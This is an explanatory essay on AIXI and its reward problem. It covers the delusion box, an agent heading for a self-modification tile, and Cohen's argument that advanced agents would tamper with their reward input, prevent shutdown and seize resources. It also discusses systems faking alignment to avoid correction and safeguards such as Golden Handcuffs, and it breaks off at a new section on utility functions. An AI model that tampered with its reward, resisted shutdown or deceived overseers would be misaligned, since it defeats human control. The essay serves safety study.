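# AIXI's reward problem: valuing the future directly or through human preferences

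## What is AIXI, and how does it choose its actions?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent, a system that acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and learns to make the score high. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as his answer to the theoretical question of how best to learn and act in an unknown world with unlimited computing power. Unlimited computing power does not answer the question by itself. A machine with unlimited time can play perfect chess by searching every line of play, but Hutter argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that it still cannot drive a car, because nobody has stated that problem precisely enough for a search to begin.

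Nobody can build AIXI, but researchers use it as a limiting case. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place it at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence and suggest that it relates to working AI systems roughly as thermodynamics relates to engine design. AIXI is useful for studying what an AI system should aim at. When a real system fails, it is often hard to tell whether the cause was bad predictions, weak planning or a badly chosen goal. AIXI takes prediction and planning to their limit, so researchers can study the goal by itself.

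### Actions, percepts and rewards

The model divides the world into an agent and an environment, which exchange signals in numbered cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$. The environment then returns a percept $e_k$, which has two parts: an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, and a policy is a rule that maps every possible history to a next action.

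Most reinforcement learning works with situations that recur, so the learner can refer to what happened last time. Hutter uses whole histories instead, because he has in mind an agent at least as complex as a human, with something like video images for percepts. Such an agent encounters almost every percept only once.

The agent's objective is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards it receives. Hutter shows why the sum matters with a series of chess games, played one move per cycle, in which the agent receives a reward of 1 only when it wins a game. An agent that maximised only the next reward would play very badly, since almost no move earns a reward. If it instead looks ahead much further than the length of a game, it tries to win as many games as possible, as quickly as possible. The horizon is the number of future steps included in the sum.

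Fixing the horizon at a lifetime of $m$ steps keeps the sum of rewards finite, but nothing after step $m$ counts. The alternative is to discount by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by a factor $\gamma_t$, with the factors chosen to add up to a finite number. The return is then finite even over an infinite future. With $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, a reward of 1 counts for a half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and less than a thousandth at the tenth.

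*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example with these factors. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it is chosen there is an even chance that the interaction ends, with no reward then or later. Always choosing action 1 gives a return of $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\ldots = 1$. Always choosing action 2 doubles each reward, but the chance of receiving it halves with every step, so the expected return is $2(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\ldots) = \tfrac23$. A policy's expected return is called its value, so always choosing action 1 has the higher value.

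The theory does not determine which discount to use, so somebody has to choose one. Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrariness in his model, and Genewein and colleagues agree that, for tasks without a fixed end, there is no uniquely right balance between near and distant rewards.

### Weighting hypotheses by length

AIXI does not know its environment, so it cannot find the best policy by search alone. The only assumption is that some computable process generates the percepts. AIXI therefore needs a prior, which gives a starting weight to every hypothesis about that process.

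Hutter took the prior from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a general method for predicting sequences of symbols. In his method, a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, receives coin flips as its program. The chance that the flips produce a particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, because each further bit halves it. A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The probability of an observed sequence is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with that sequence. This weighting is called the universal prior. Every explanation that fits the data keeps some weight, but short explanations start with far more than long ones, which gives Occam's razor a mathematical form.

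The method has a strong guarantee for pure prediction. Suppose the shortest program for the true sequence has $K$ bits, and we count an error of $(1-p)^2$ each time the predictor gives the correct next symbol probability $p$. Hutter's exposition gives a bound showing that these errors add up to at most about $0.35K$ over the whole infinite sequence. So if a binary sequence has a 100-bit program, the predictor can give the correct bit a probability below 1/2 fewer than 140 times.

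AIXI extends the idea from prediction to action. A hypothesis is a program that reads the agent's actions and writes percepts, and each percept may depend only on the actions up to that point. Each percept includes a reward, so every such program is a hypothesis about both how the world works and when the agent receives reward.

### The equation

Write $a_{1:m}$ for the actions from cycle 1 to the last cycle $m$ that counts, $e_{1:m}$ for the percepts, $U$ for the universal machine and $\ell(q)$ for the length of program $q$ in bits. In cycle $k$, AIXI takes the action

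$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\,\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\bigl(r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

The innermost sum runs over every program $q$ that prints the percepts $e_{1:m}$ when it reads the actions $a_{1:m}$. The first $k-1$ of those actions and percepts are the real history. The rest are one imagined continuation. So the sum is the total weight of all programs that reproduce everything so far and also predict this particular future. A program that gets a single past percept wrong contributes nothing from then on, and that is all the learning there is: the formula has no separate rule for updating beliefs, because striking out the refuted programs does the same work. (Dividing by the total weight of the surviving programs would turn the weights into proper probabilities.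 Hutter leaves the division out, since it is the same for every action and cannot change which one comes out on top.)

The bracket to its left is the return from the current cycle to the horizon. A discounted version multiplies each reward by a factor $\gamma_t$.

Next, the formula alternates $\max$ and $\sum$. Each maximum picks the best action at that step, and each sum averages over the percepts the environment might return. Because the maximum over $a_{k+1}$ is to the right of the sum over $e_k$, AIXI chooses the second action separately for each possible first percept. If all the maxima were at the far left, it would choose one fixed plan and follow it regardless of what it perceived. Alternating maxima and sums in this way is called expectimax, and it is the standard way to search games that involve chance.

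The leftmost $\arg\max$ returns the action itself rather than its value. The agent performs this action, receives a real percept, adds both to its history, and repeats the whole calculation.

AIXI's calculation would be enormous even without the sum over programs. With two actions and four possible percepts, a horizon of ten steps gives $8^{10}$ branches, more than a billion, and each branch ends in a sum over infinitely many programs. When people write that AIXI "believes" or "wants" something, they are using shorthand for this calculation.

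### A worked example

Suppose only two programs remain consistent with the history, one of 2 bits and one of 4 bits. Their weights are $2^{-2}=\tfrac14$ and $2^{-4}=\tfrac1{16}$. Dividing each by the total of $\tfrac5{16}$ gives 0.8 and 0.2. The agent has two actions, $a$ and $b$, and two steps left. Each percept consists only of the reward.

| | Short program (weight 0.8) | Long program (weight 0.2) |
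|---|---|---|
| Reward for $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for $b$ | 0 | 3 |

If the agent takes $a$ first, its expected immediate reward is $0.8\times1+0.2\times0=0.8$. The percept then shows which program is right. A reward of 1 rules out the long program, and the best second action is $a$ again, which earns another 1. A reward of 0 rules out the short program, and the best second action is $b$, which earns 3. The expected reward from the second step is therefore $0.8\times1+0.2\times3=1.4$, so the total expected reward from starting with $a$ is 2.2.

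Starting with $b$ gives an expected immediate reward of $0.8\times0+0.2\times3=0.6$. AIXI can again tell the two programs apart by whether the reward is 0 or 3, so the second step is again worth 1.4. The total is 2.0, which is less than the total for starting with $a$, so AIXI takes $a$.

The best plan that ignores the first percept is to choose $a$ both times, which is worth 1.6. The other 0.6 comes from switching to $b$ in the one case out of five where $a$ turns out to be worthless.

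If we add a third action $c$ that pays 0.9 whichever program is right, $c$ wins with a horizon of one step, at 0.9 against 0.8. With a horizon of two steps, AIXI still opens with $a$. Opening with $c$ reveals nothing about which program is right, so the best follow-up is $c$ again, for a total of 1.8, which is well below the total for opening with $a$. The calculation has no separate bonus for curiosity, and information adds value only when it can raise later rewards within the horizon.

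### What the theorems cover

AIXI is incomputable, meaning that no program can carry out its calculation, and the sum over all programs is only part of the reason. Some incomputable quantities are still limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI in its original infinite-horizon form is not even limit computable. One obstacle is that it is hard to establish that two actions have exactly the same value, and the other is that the original value formula assumes an agent that survives forever. A limit-computable version exists if the agent may choose any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best and value is defined step by step.

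That still cannot be run in practice. Hutter designed a bounded variant, AIXI*tl*, to outperform any agent whose program is limited to $l$ bits and whose running time is limited to $t$. It needs computation time of the order $t\cdot2^l$, so each extra bit doubles the time. People do run crude approximations. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) ran several in a web browser, in mazes of ten by ten tiles, and replaced the infinite set of programs with small classes of models. When he cut the search per move very low, even an agent that knew the maze never found the tile that dispenses reward.

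According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other policy has a higher expected return, averaged over all computable environments with the weights of the universal prior. This holds almost by definition, since AIXI's equation maximises that average. It does not guarantee that AIXI does well in any given environment. Hutter gives a counterexample with two environments in which the first action decides all later rewards. In one, action 1 leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 for ever, and action 0 leads to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever. In the other, the two are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in must end up in hell in one of them. Hutter still expected AIXI to be universally optimal in some sense yet to be made precise, but he labelled this a claim, not a theorem.

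AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. For Solomonoff's predictor this hardly matters, since changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee, which undid much of the case Hutter had made for AIXI's optimality twelve years earlier.

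The paper's main construction is the dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable policy $\pi$, however bad. It uses a "hell" environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The prior mixes the two, giving the hell environment $1/\varepsilon$ times the weight of the ordinary mixture. This is still a legitimate universal prior because every computable environment keeps some weight. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the hell environment holds about 91 per cent of the weight, so deviating is worth at most about 0.09, even if it leads to maximum reward in every other case. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ as long as $\pi$'s expected value stays above 0.1.

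Experience does not correct this, because the two environments produce identical percepts as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The evidence therefore never shifts weight from one to the other, and the agent never takes the step that would show that the threat is empty. Leike and Hutter apply this to predicting bits. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can settle on a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin. If the horizon is a single step, however, AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences, because it ignores the future and therefore the threat. The later *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself.

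The same paper greatly weakened two earlier results in AIXI's favour. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected return under the universal prior. AIXI gets the top score, but only if the agent and the test use the same machine. With a different machine, an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and under a suitable prior, an agent that does nothing can score very close to the maximum. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

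Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and nobody would pick one by accident, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural" that would rule them out. One could require a machine on which an ordinary reference machine is easy to simulate, but then the result depends on the choice of reference machine. Forced exploration frees an agent from its prior, but the best-known design of this kind must take actions that it rates as very probably harmful or dangerous. Reassuringly, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value as it follows that policy, though it may never learn what it would have gained by acting differently.

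Bad priors are a separate problem from the question of goals, though. They make AIXI collect too little reward. The problem with using reward as a goal is worst when AIXI has a good prior, because it then learns quickly what produces reward and is very good at getting it.

### Outside its own world

In Hutter's formal model, the agent and the environment are two machines connected by two tapes. One tape carries the agent's actions to the environment, and the other carries percepts back. Each machine also has a private work tape. The hypotheses $q$ model only the environment. They take the agent's actions as input without modeling how the agent produces them.

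Unlike AIXI, a real machine sits in a room, draws power, and has a case that somebody in the room can open. AIXI's hypotheses may include the room and the person, but none includes AIXI's own calculation as something happening there. The closest a hypothesis can come to representing a power failure is a world that stops sending percepts. Genewein and colleagues point out that this gap is one of principle, because the hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not, so no hypothesis can contain AIXI or a second AIXI.

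This is the embedded-agency objection, a name that comes from Demski and Garrabrant. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, try to answer it in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) by changing what a hypothesis is. Their agents weigh whole "universes", each containing both the agent and its surroundings, and predict their own actions along with their percepts. The change matters most when an agent meets others like itself. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect under the classical analysis. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and it cooperates because joint cooperation gives each more reward than joint defection. For such mutual prediction to be consistent, hypotheses must be able to contain other agents of the same kind. The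 paper achieves this with a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that, like AIXI, cannot be built. The objection still applies to the original AIXI. The formal repair changes how agents model themselves and other agents, but they still aim to maximize reward.

The reward also comes from the environment. In the equation, $r_k$ is part of the percept $e_k$, and the program $q$ outputs it. Genewein and colleagues therefore count the reward function as part of the environment, along with the laws governing how it changes. Hutter chose this arrangement because he expected that people would ultimately be the environment the agent communicates with, and he wrote that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

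That is a plan for using the model. Hutter's equation includes a reward, $r_k$, but does not specify who or what supplies it. The number could come from a person pressing a button, a sensor, a scoring program or a short circuit, and the equation would treat it the same way. Because the model does not distinguish the right sources from the wrong ones, it allows for reward tampering, where the agent raises the number by changing the process that produces it. Wyeth and Hutter generalise the model so that a utility function over histories can replace the return, but then somebody has to supply that function.

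## Why does AIXI pursue the reward signal instead of what the signal stands for?

Suppose a person with a button sits next to the machine. When the machine does something useful, the person presses the button and the next percept carries a reward of 1. Otherwise the reward is 0. The person hopes that the machine will learn to be useful.

Some of the programs that fit AIXI's history produce a reward whenever the person is pleased, and others produce one whenever the button is pressed. So far, the person has pressed the button whenever they were pleased and at no other time, so both kinds of program produce the same rewards and the history can't rule out either.

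The two kinds of program differ only in their predictions about events that have not happened yet, such as a book falling on the button at night. The best plan therefore depends on which programs AIXI gives more weight. If the person's pleasure produces the reward, AIXI should go on being useful. If the button produces it, putting a brick on the button works at least as well as being useful, and works better over a long horizon because people get tired, change their minds and spend time away.

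The programs about the button are the correct ones, because that is how the person wired the machine, and what the person had in mind was never part of the percept. AIXI makes no mistake if it comes to prefer these programs, and a better prior or more varied experience would only lead it to prefer them sooner.

### The delusion box

According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau modeled this problem formally and asked which other agents share it.

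Their delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the world. Every observation passes through it, and part of each action is a small program that sets how the box alters the observation. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at any step. The outside world does not receive the program, so using the box has no side effects. The box represents any real shortcut, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out the reward.

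Ring and Orseau compare four agents, all built like AIXI except for what they maximise and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What counts as success | What the box makes possible | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | High rewards | Setting every reward to 1 | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Displaying the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal | Yes |
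| Prediction-seeking | Guessing the next observation correctly | Replacing the world with a sequence that is easy to guess | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses about the world as possible | Reading back its own output | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent the argument is a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to having a delusion box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Programming the box to output 1 is worth at least $p$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, even if we assume that honest work earns the full reward wherever there is no box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

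$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91, so an agent that already does well needs to be surer of its shortcut. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach the threshold.

The goal-seeking agent is much easier to tempt because its objective halves the value of success with every step of delay. If faking the goal takes three steps and reaching it takes ten, a belief in the box of only $2^{-7}$, under one per cent, is enough to tempt it. This agent has no reward channel, so the problem is not limited to rewards. It can arise wherever success depends only on what reaches the agent's sensors.

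The knowledge-seeking agent avoids this problem because it learns nothing from output it wrote itself. At most, it can learn from the box that the box exists, and it can learn far more from the rest of the world. This is little help to somebody who wants a useful machine, since the agent seeks only knowledge.

Of the three agents that use the box, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. The reinforcement-learning agent can fake the reward and keep its observations accurate. This matters in the second half of the paper, where the world can overwrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning policy is then identical to the policy of an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. With the box running, every reward is 1 as long as the code is intact, so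 the agent can lose reward only if its code changes. They present these results as "statements" with supporting "arguments", mostly short of full proofs, and the equivalence applies to an agent that already knows its environment.

Aslanides put a shortcut to reward in one of his browser mazes. Besides the tile that dispenses reward, the maze contains a "self-modification" tile that makes every later percept maximally rewarding. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches for the dispenser until the self-modification tile comes within six steps, then heads straight for that tile. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action yields the same reward. The change of course at exactly that distance suggests that the agent's model already included what the tile does. If so, the demonstration shows that an agent will plan to use a shortcut it knows about, but leaves open whether it would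 discover one by itself.

### From a harmless test to control of the signal

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne conclude in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for the shortcut and then defend it, if six assumptions hold. Cohen goes through the assumptions in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

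Suppose the designers have a magic box that displays how good the state of the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. This makes their job easier than it could ever be in reality, because they don't have to worry about measuring the wrong thing. A camera points at the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

Two hypotheses fit every reward the agent has received so far. The "distal" hypothesis, as Cohen calls it, is that the reward equals the number on the box. The "proximal" hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. Another possibility is that it equals the number sent down the wire. An agent that acted on the distal hypothesis would improve the world, because the box measures how good the world is, whereas an agent that acts on the proximal hypothesis has a reason to control what is in front of the camera.

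Cohen assumes that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person does. His example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do well, it has to spend the early rounds guessing what scores points and testing those guesses, then use what it learned in the remaining rounds. Some narrow tasks need no such reasoning because a policy tuned in advance can do them well, and the argument doesn't apply to a system of that kind.

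The agent must also not dismiss the near hypothesis from the outset, and whether it does depends on its task. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than an explanation involving a planet, a computer on it, and a circuit in the computer that records the result. A rational chess agent would spend no effort on the longer explanation, and Cohen accepts that his argument fails for it. An agent that does general work in the world needs a detailed model of computers and cameras anyway, so the near hypothesis adds very little complexity.

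During training, designers might try to give the agent evidence against the near hypothesis by occasionally showing the camera false numbers and pressing a button that means "this one does not count". The near hypothesis would still fit the evidence with a small amendment, that the reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing that button. Cohen thinks enough such interventions might make the near hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and he would like somebody to test this.

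The agent can separate the two hypotheses by slipping a card with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the card, because the reward comes from the camera, and that match will rule out the far hypothesis.

Cohen needs two assumptions at this point, that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and that experiments are cheap. A small example shows how they work together. Say that honest work earns 0.9 per step on either hypothesis, while a card that reads "1" earns 1 per step if the near hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false. The agent can try the card once and then stick with whichever turns out better. If nobody interferes and $m$ steps remain, trying the card pays whenever the agent gives the near hypothesis a probability above

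$$\frac{9}{9+m}.$$

With five steps left, the agent must give the near hypothesis a probability of at least 0.64 for the test to be worthwhile. With a hundred steps left, the threshold is 0.08, and with a million, it is nine in a million. A long horizon therefore makes almost any suspicion worth checking, but when the horizon is very short, the test uses up too much of the remaining time. The agent may also fail to plan rationally. Cohen has designed an agent that is too pessimistic to try the card, but he does not expect anyone to build one by accident.

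Once the agent has its test result, putting up a card for just an afternoon would be a poor plan, because people would notice and switch the agent off, ending the rewards. The interviewer asks why the agent wouldn't do something easier and edit the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen replies that it might, but it would still have to prevent interference, because the cell is only as safe as the computer around it.

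The agent also never finishes securing its reward signal. If a further measure, such as a defence against comets, raises the probability of maximum reward over the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, the agent takes it, because its objective does not penalise using energy, even energy that people need to grow food. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

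The remaining assumptions are that some sequence of available actions leads to this degree of control, and that an advanced agent can beat weaker opponents in any winnable game. Designers could try to make the first assumption false. Cohen describes a sealed room in which the agent can only show text to an operator locked in with it, and the agent's objective excludes any reward after the door opens. At worst, it then manipulates the operator. Cohen expects an agent that is not much cleverer than people to behave well, since anything that looked bad would get it switched off. This makes the argument hard to test, because we should see weaker agents behave well whether or not he is right about stronger ones.

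He thinks using other reward-maximising agents as guards does not help either. A cleverer agent could offer to secure the guards' rewards along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse.

AIXI satisfies the assumptions about reasoning by definition. The weight it gives the near hypothesis depends on its prior, and a dogmatic prior could keep it away from the card forever. Whether control is possible depends on the world and on what the agent's actions can affect.

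Cohen says that for real systems, our uncertainty about the outcome becomes uncertainty about whether the argument's assumptions hold. He thinks the outcome is likely in practice, though he does not rule out that agents of this kind are eighty years away. The paper extends the argument to agents that infer their goal by watching people, which face their own near and far hypotheses.

### Is the reward a message?

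Some critics accept all of this about AIXI but deny that it tells us much about future AI. A person who presses the reward button is trying to tell the machine what behaviour they want, and the number is only the means. AIXI solves the problem of reinforcement learning over whole histories, which leaves this out. The goal in that problem is a high return, whether or not the reward conveys anything about the behaviour somebody wants. We should therefore expect an agent that solves it perfectly to ignore the person's message.

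Developers care a great deal whether the reward signal conveys what they want. At present they first train a model on a large shared body of data, then apply reinforcement learning in bounded episodes, through a reward channel that is fairly hard for the model to reach. Short episodes make it easier to judge what deserves a reward. The critics expect developers to move to longer tasks only as far as the signal keeps working, and conclude that theorists should study a different problem, in which the machine has to use a person's signals to find out what that person wants.

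This describes AIXI correctly, but restating the problem may not remove the difficulty. A machine that treats the reward as a message still has to work out what the message is about, using only the message it receives. Cohen tells Hear This Idea that by reward he means any observation that the algorithm takes as evidence about its goal, which includes messages. Such observations arrive through physical equipment, which the machine could interfere with.

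Critics reply, with good reason, that people also receive everything through their senses, know this, and still learn what others want. So receiving the signal through physical equipment cannot by itself stop a machine from learning what people want. The machine needs something in its prior or objective that ties the signal to the person who sends it. AIXI and Cohen's video-game player both lack this. A design that starts from human preferences is an attempt to supply it.

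### Do trained systems seek reward at all?

Nobody programs a neural network to calculate expected reward as AIXI does. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to make behavior that earned reward more likely, and the network doesn't need to receive the reward number itself. In "Reward is not the optimization target", alignment researcher Alex Turner argues from this that reward shapes what a system does without becoming what it seeks. The interviewer on Hear This Idea compares training to breeding. A breeder who keeps choosing the best performer from each litter of ten dogs ends up with dogs that perform well but know nothing about the selection.

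Cohen answers by returning to the series of video games. A network that is always given new games cannot store the right goal for each of them in its weights. It has to use something on the screen, such as the score, as information about what to do, and it can interfere with whatever it uses. He also doubts that a system could collect far more reward than any person could unless it was trying to.

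He admits that part of the dispute is about words. He would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, and someone else would say that it just wants to win, but they mean the same thing. He prefers his wording because it shows how strong a built-in bias the harmless outcome requires. But his reply does not establish a conclusion about reward in the strict sense. One of his examples is an assistant that cares only about hearing people say "perfect, that's great". Such an assistant might well tamper with its microphone, but it would be pursuing praise, which could differ from the number that the developers compute.

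Natural selection rewards reproductive success, yet most people do not pursue it as a goal, which looks like a counterexample to Cohen's argument. Cohen replies that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser that works only on lives people have actually lived, and that it has not had time to adapt human motives to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can generate imagined cases, find where a rule of thumb stops earning reward, and correct it before such a case arises.

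Wyeth (2026), in the discussion of *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, concedes to Turner that today's systems do not receive rewards while they work. He expects this to change because companies want systems that keep learning through tasks lasting weeks. Rewards would then arrive many times during a task, and developers might put them directly into the text the system reads.

Wyeth lists three ways in which the system might not care about reward. The mechanism that turned rewards into learning may work differently after deployment, so that whatever the system pursued in training no longer makes sense. A system that becomes much more capable may reflect on itself and stop caring about reward, but keep acting as if it cared in order to avoid correction. Or the system may always have preferred a stand-in that matched reward closely until circumstances changed.

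Conversations with Cohen have made Wyeth less worried about the last two. Training pushes a system towards reward across a very wide range of tasks and several changes of setting. He asks why a new year or a new president would flip the system's goal without also ruining its abilities. In the same discussion, Cohen writes that he does not think such a mismatch is likely in highly advanced agents. Wyeth is less sure and says he is still confused about parts of the question.

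This argument depends mostly on the comparison between goals and abilities, which may not hold. A system that loses an ability does worse at almost anything it attempts, but a system in which only the goal shifts can still do very well by the new goal, so it has no failures to learn from unless somebody keeps correcting it. Neither Wyeth nor Cohen offers an experiment that would settle this. Even if Turner is right, that alone would not be reassuring, since Wyeth considers a capable system that pursues some unknown stand-in to be dangerous as well.

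### Keeping the reward and adding caution

Cohen thinks the most promising line of research is to design agents for which at least one of his assumptions fails. His own main attempt targets the assumption of rational planning. He and Hutter designed an agent that collects all the hypotheses that explain its past reasonably well and judges each plan by the one under which that plan does worst. If every plan looks bad, the agent hands control to a mentor, who may be a human.

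Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect from a simpler change. The real environment's rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large, which the agent never receives. After long experience of rewards between 0 and 1, the agent has little left to gain and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose, like an employee whose pay is too good to risk losing.

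The agent follows the ordinary AIXI calculation as long as the value it expects stays above $-1$. Discounting is scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. If the agent assigns probability $q$ to receiving $-L$ for ever, its expected value is at most

$$(1-q)\cdot1+q\cdot(-L)=1-(L+1)\,q.$$

This reaches $-1$ when $q=2/(L+1)$. With $L=999$, a suspicion of 0.2 per cent is enough to make the agent hand over to a mentor.

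The suspicion comes from the universal prior. For any event $E$ that has not happened yet, AIXI's hypotheses include programs that match the world perfectly until $E$ and produce $-L$ for ever afterwards. Experience cannot refute these programs before $E$ happens, and they have more weight when $E$ has a shorter description. Leike and Hutter used a similar "hell" to show how a bad prior can paralyse AIXI, while Ebtekar and Cohen use the idea as a safety device. When a mentor brings about $E$ and nothing terrible follows, the programs that predicted disaster are ruled out, and the agent gradually becomes willing to bring about $E$ too.

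If $L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$ and $C$ is a fixed constant, the agent's own planning provably never brings about $E$ before a mentor has done so. The guarantee covers catastrophes that have a short description and that the mentors would never cause, so nobody has to list them in advance. Each extra bit in the description doubles the required $L$.

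An agent that never leaves familiar situations might never learn anything, so the design includes exploration led by mentors. At step $t$, the agent hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability $t^{-1/3}$, which is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step 1,000,000. The mentor stays in charge for a period that grows slowly over time. Ebtekar and Cohen show that, in the first $T$ steps, the number on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$ for any small $\varepsilon$, so the share of such steps shrinks towards zero. The expected number of handovers for safety is finite over the agent's whole life. Raising $L$ makes the agent more cautious but loosens both bounds, so it learns more slowly.

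The approach has considerable drawbacks. The agent is as incomputable as AIXI, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. It treats good surprises like bad ones, so it may be unable to reach a simple outcome that is beyond the mentors, such as a level of performance no human can reach. The mentors must also avoid catastrophe in whatever situation the agent leaves them. And the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor who takes over may be unable to stop.

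Golden Handcuffs also leaves the agent's goal unchanged, so in familiar situations the agent still maximises the signal. The theorem protects against tampering that is both new and simple to describe, so tampering that needs a long description, or that resembles something a mentor once did, may still occur.

As a precaution, developers who apply reinforcement learning to a language model usually add a penalty for straying from a base model that has learned to predict human text. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence the agent's actions give, on average, that they came from the agent and not from the base model. They hope that an agent that stays close to an imitation of people will avoid actions that people would never take.

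*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why keeping an agent close to an imitator of a trusted person can fail to keep it close to the person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a one in a hundred chance. An agent that matches the imitator exactly will take the action one time in a hundred, which puts it at zero distance from the imitator but infinite distance from the person.

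Their main theorem shows that the problem is worse. An ideal imitator with a universal prior considers every computable hypothesis about the person. Each hypothesis has a twin in which the person behaves the same way until some new event $E$, then pursues a nearly maximal reward. The twin fits the record equally well, and its program is longer only by the code for $E$, the reward objective and a search over policies, plus one number that the search needs. If that adds 20 bits, the imitator must assign the twins a total probability of about one in a million. An agent that waits for $E$ and then follows the reward-maximising policy therefore incurs a total penalty of about 20 bits over the rest of its life, which is almost nothing per action when spread over a million actions.

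More training data barely helps. With more data, fewer simple events are new, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated one. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

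Golden Handcuffs relies on the same fact about the universal prior, which is that an open-minded learner in a new situation cannot rule out simple hypotheses about what happens next. Hypotheses about disaster make the agent more cautious, while hypotheses about what a trusted person might do leave it freer to act.

To see whether this matters outside the theory, Cohen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model, with a penalty for straying from the base model, Mixtral-8x7B. The base model did not assign very low probability to simple behaviour, and the agent exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. The result supports the part of the argument about imitators, but the experiment does not test whether the policies that earn nearly maximal reward are simple enough for a real base model to avoid assigning them very low probability.

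The proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading its belief over everything a person might conceivably do. In theory this closes the gap, but the ideal version is intractable and could not be tested. Even a workable version would have a drawback. Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, says that pessimism, imitation and short horizons all seem to make a system less capable, and that without international coordination developers may race to leave them out.

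## Does replacing the reward with a utility function solve the problem?

Cohen's safeguards make AIXI more careful but don't change its goal. A more direct response is to change the goal by writing a utility function, the designer's own scoring rule, into the agent's equation. Unlike a reward, which comes from outside by a route the agent may be able to reach, a utility function is part of the calculation the agent uses to compare plans.

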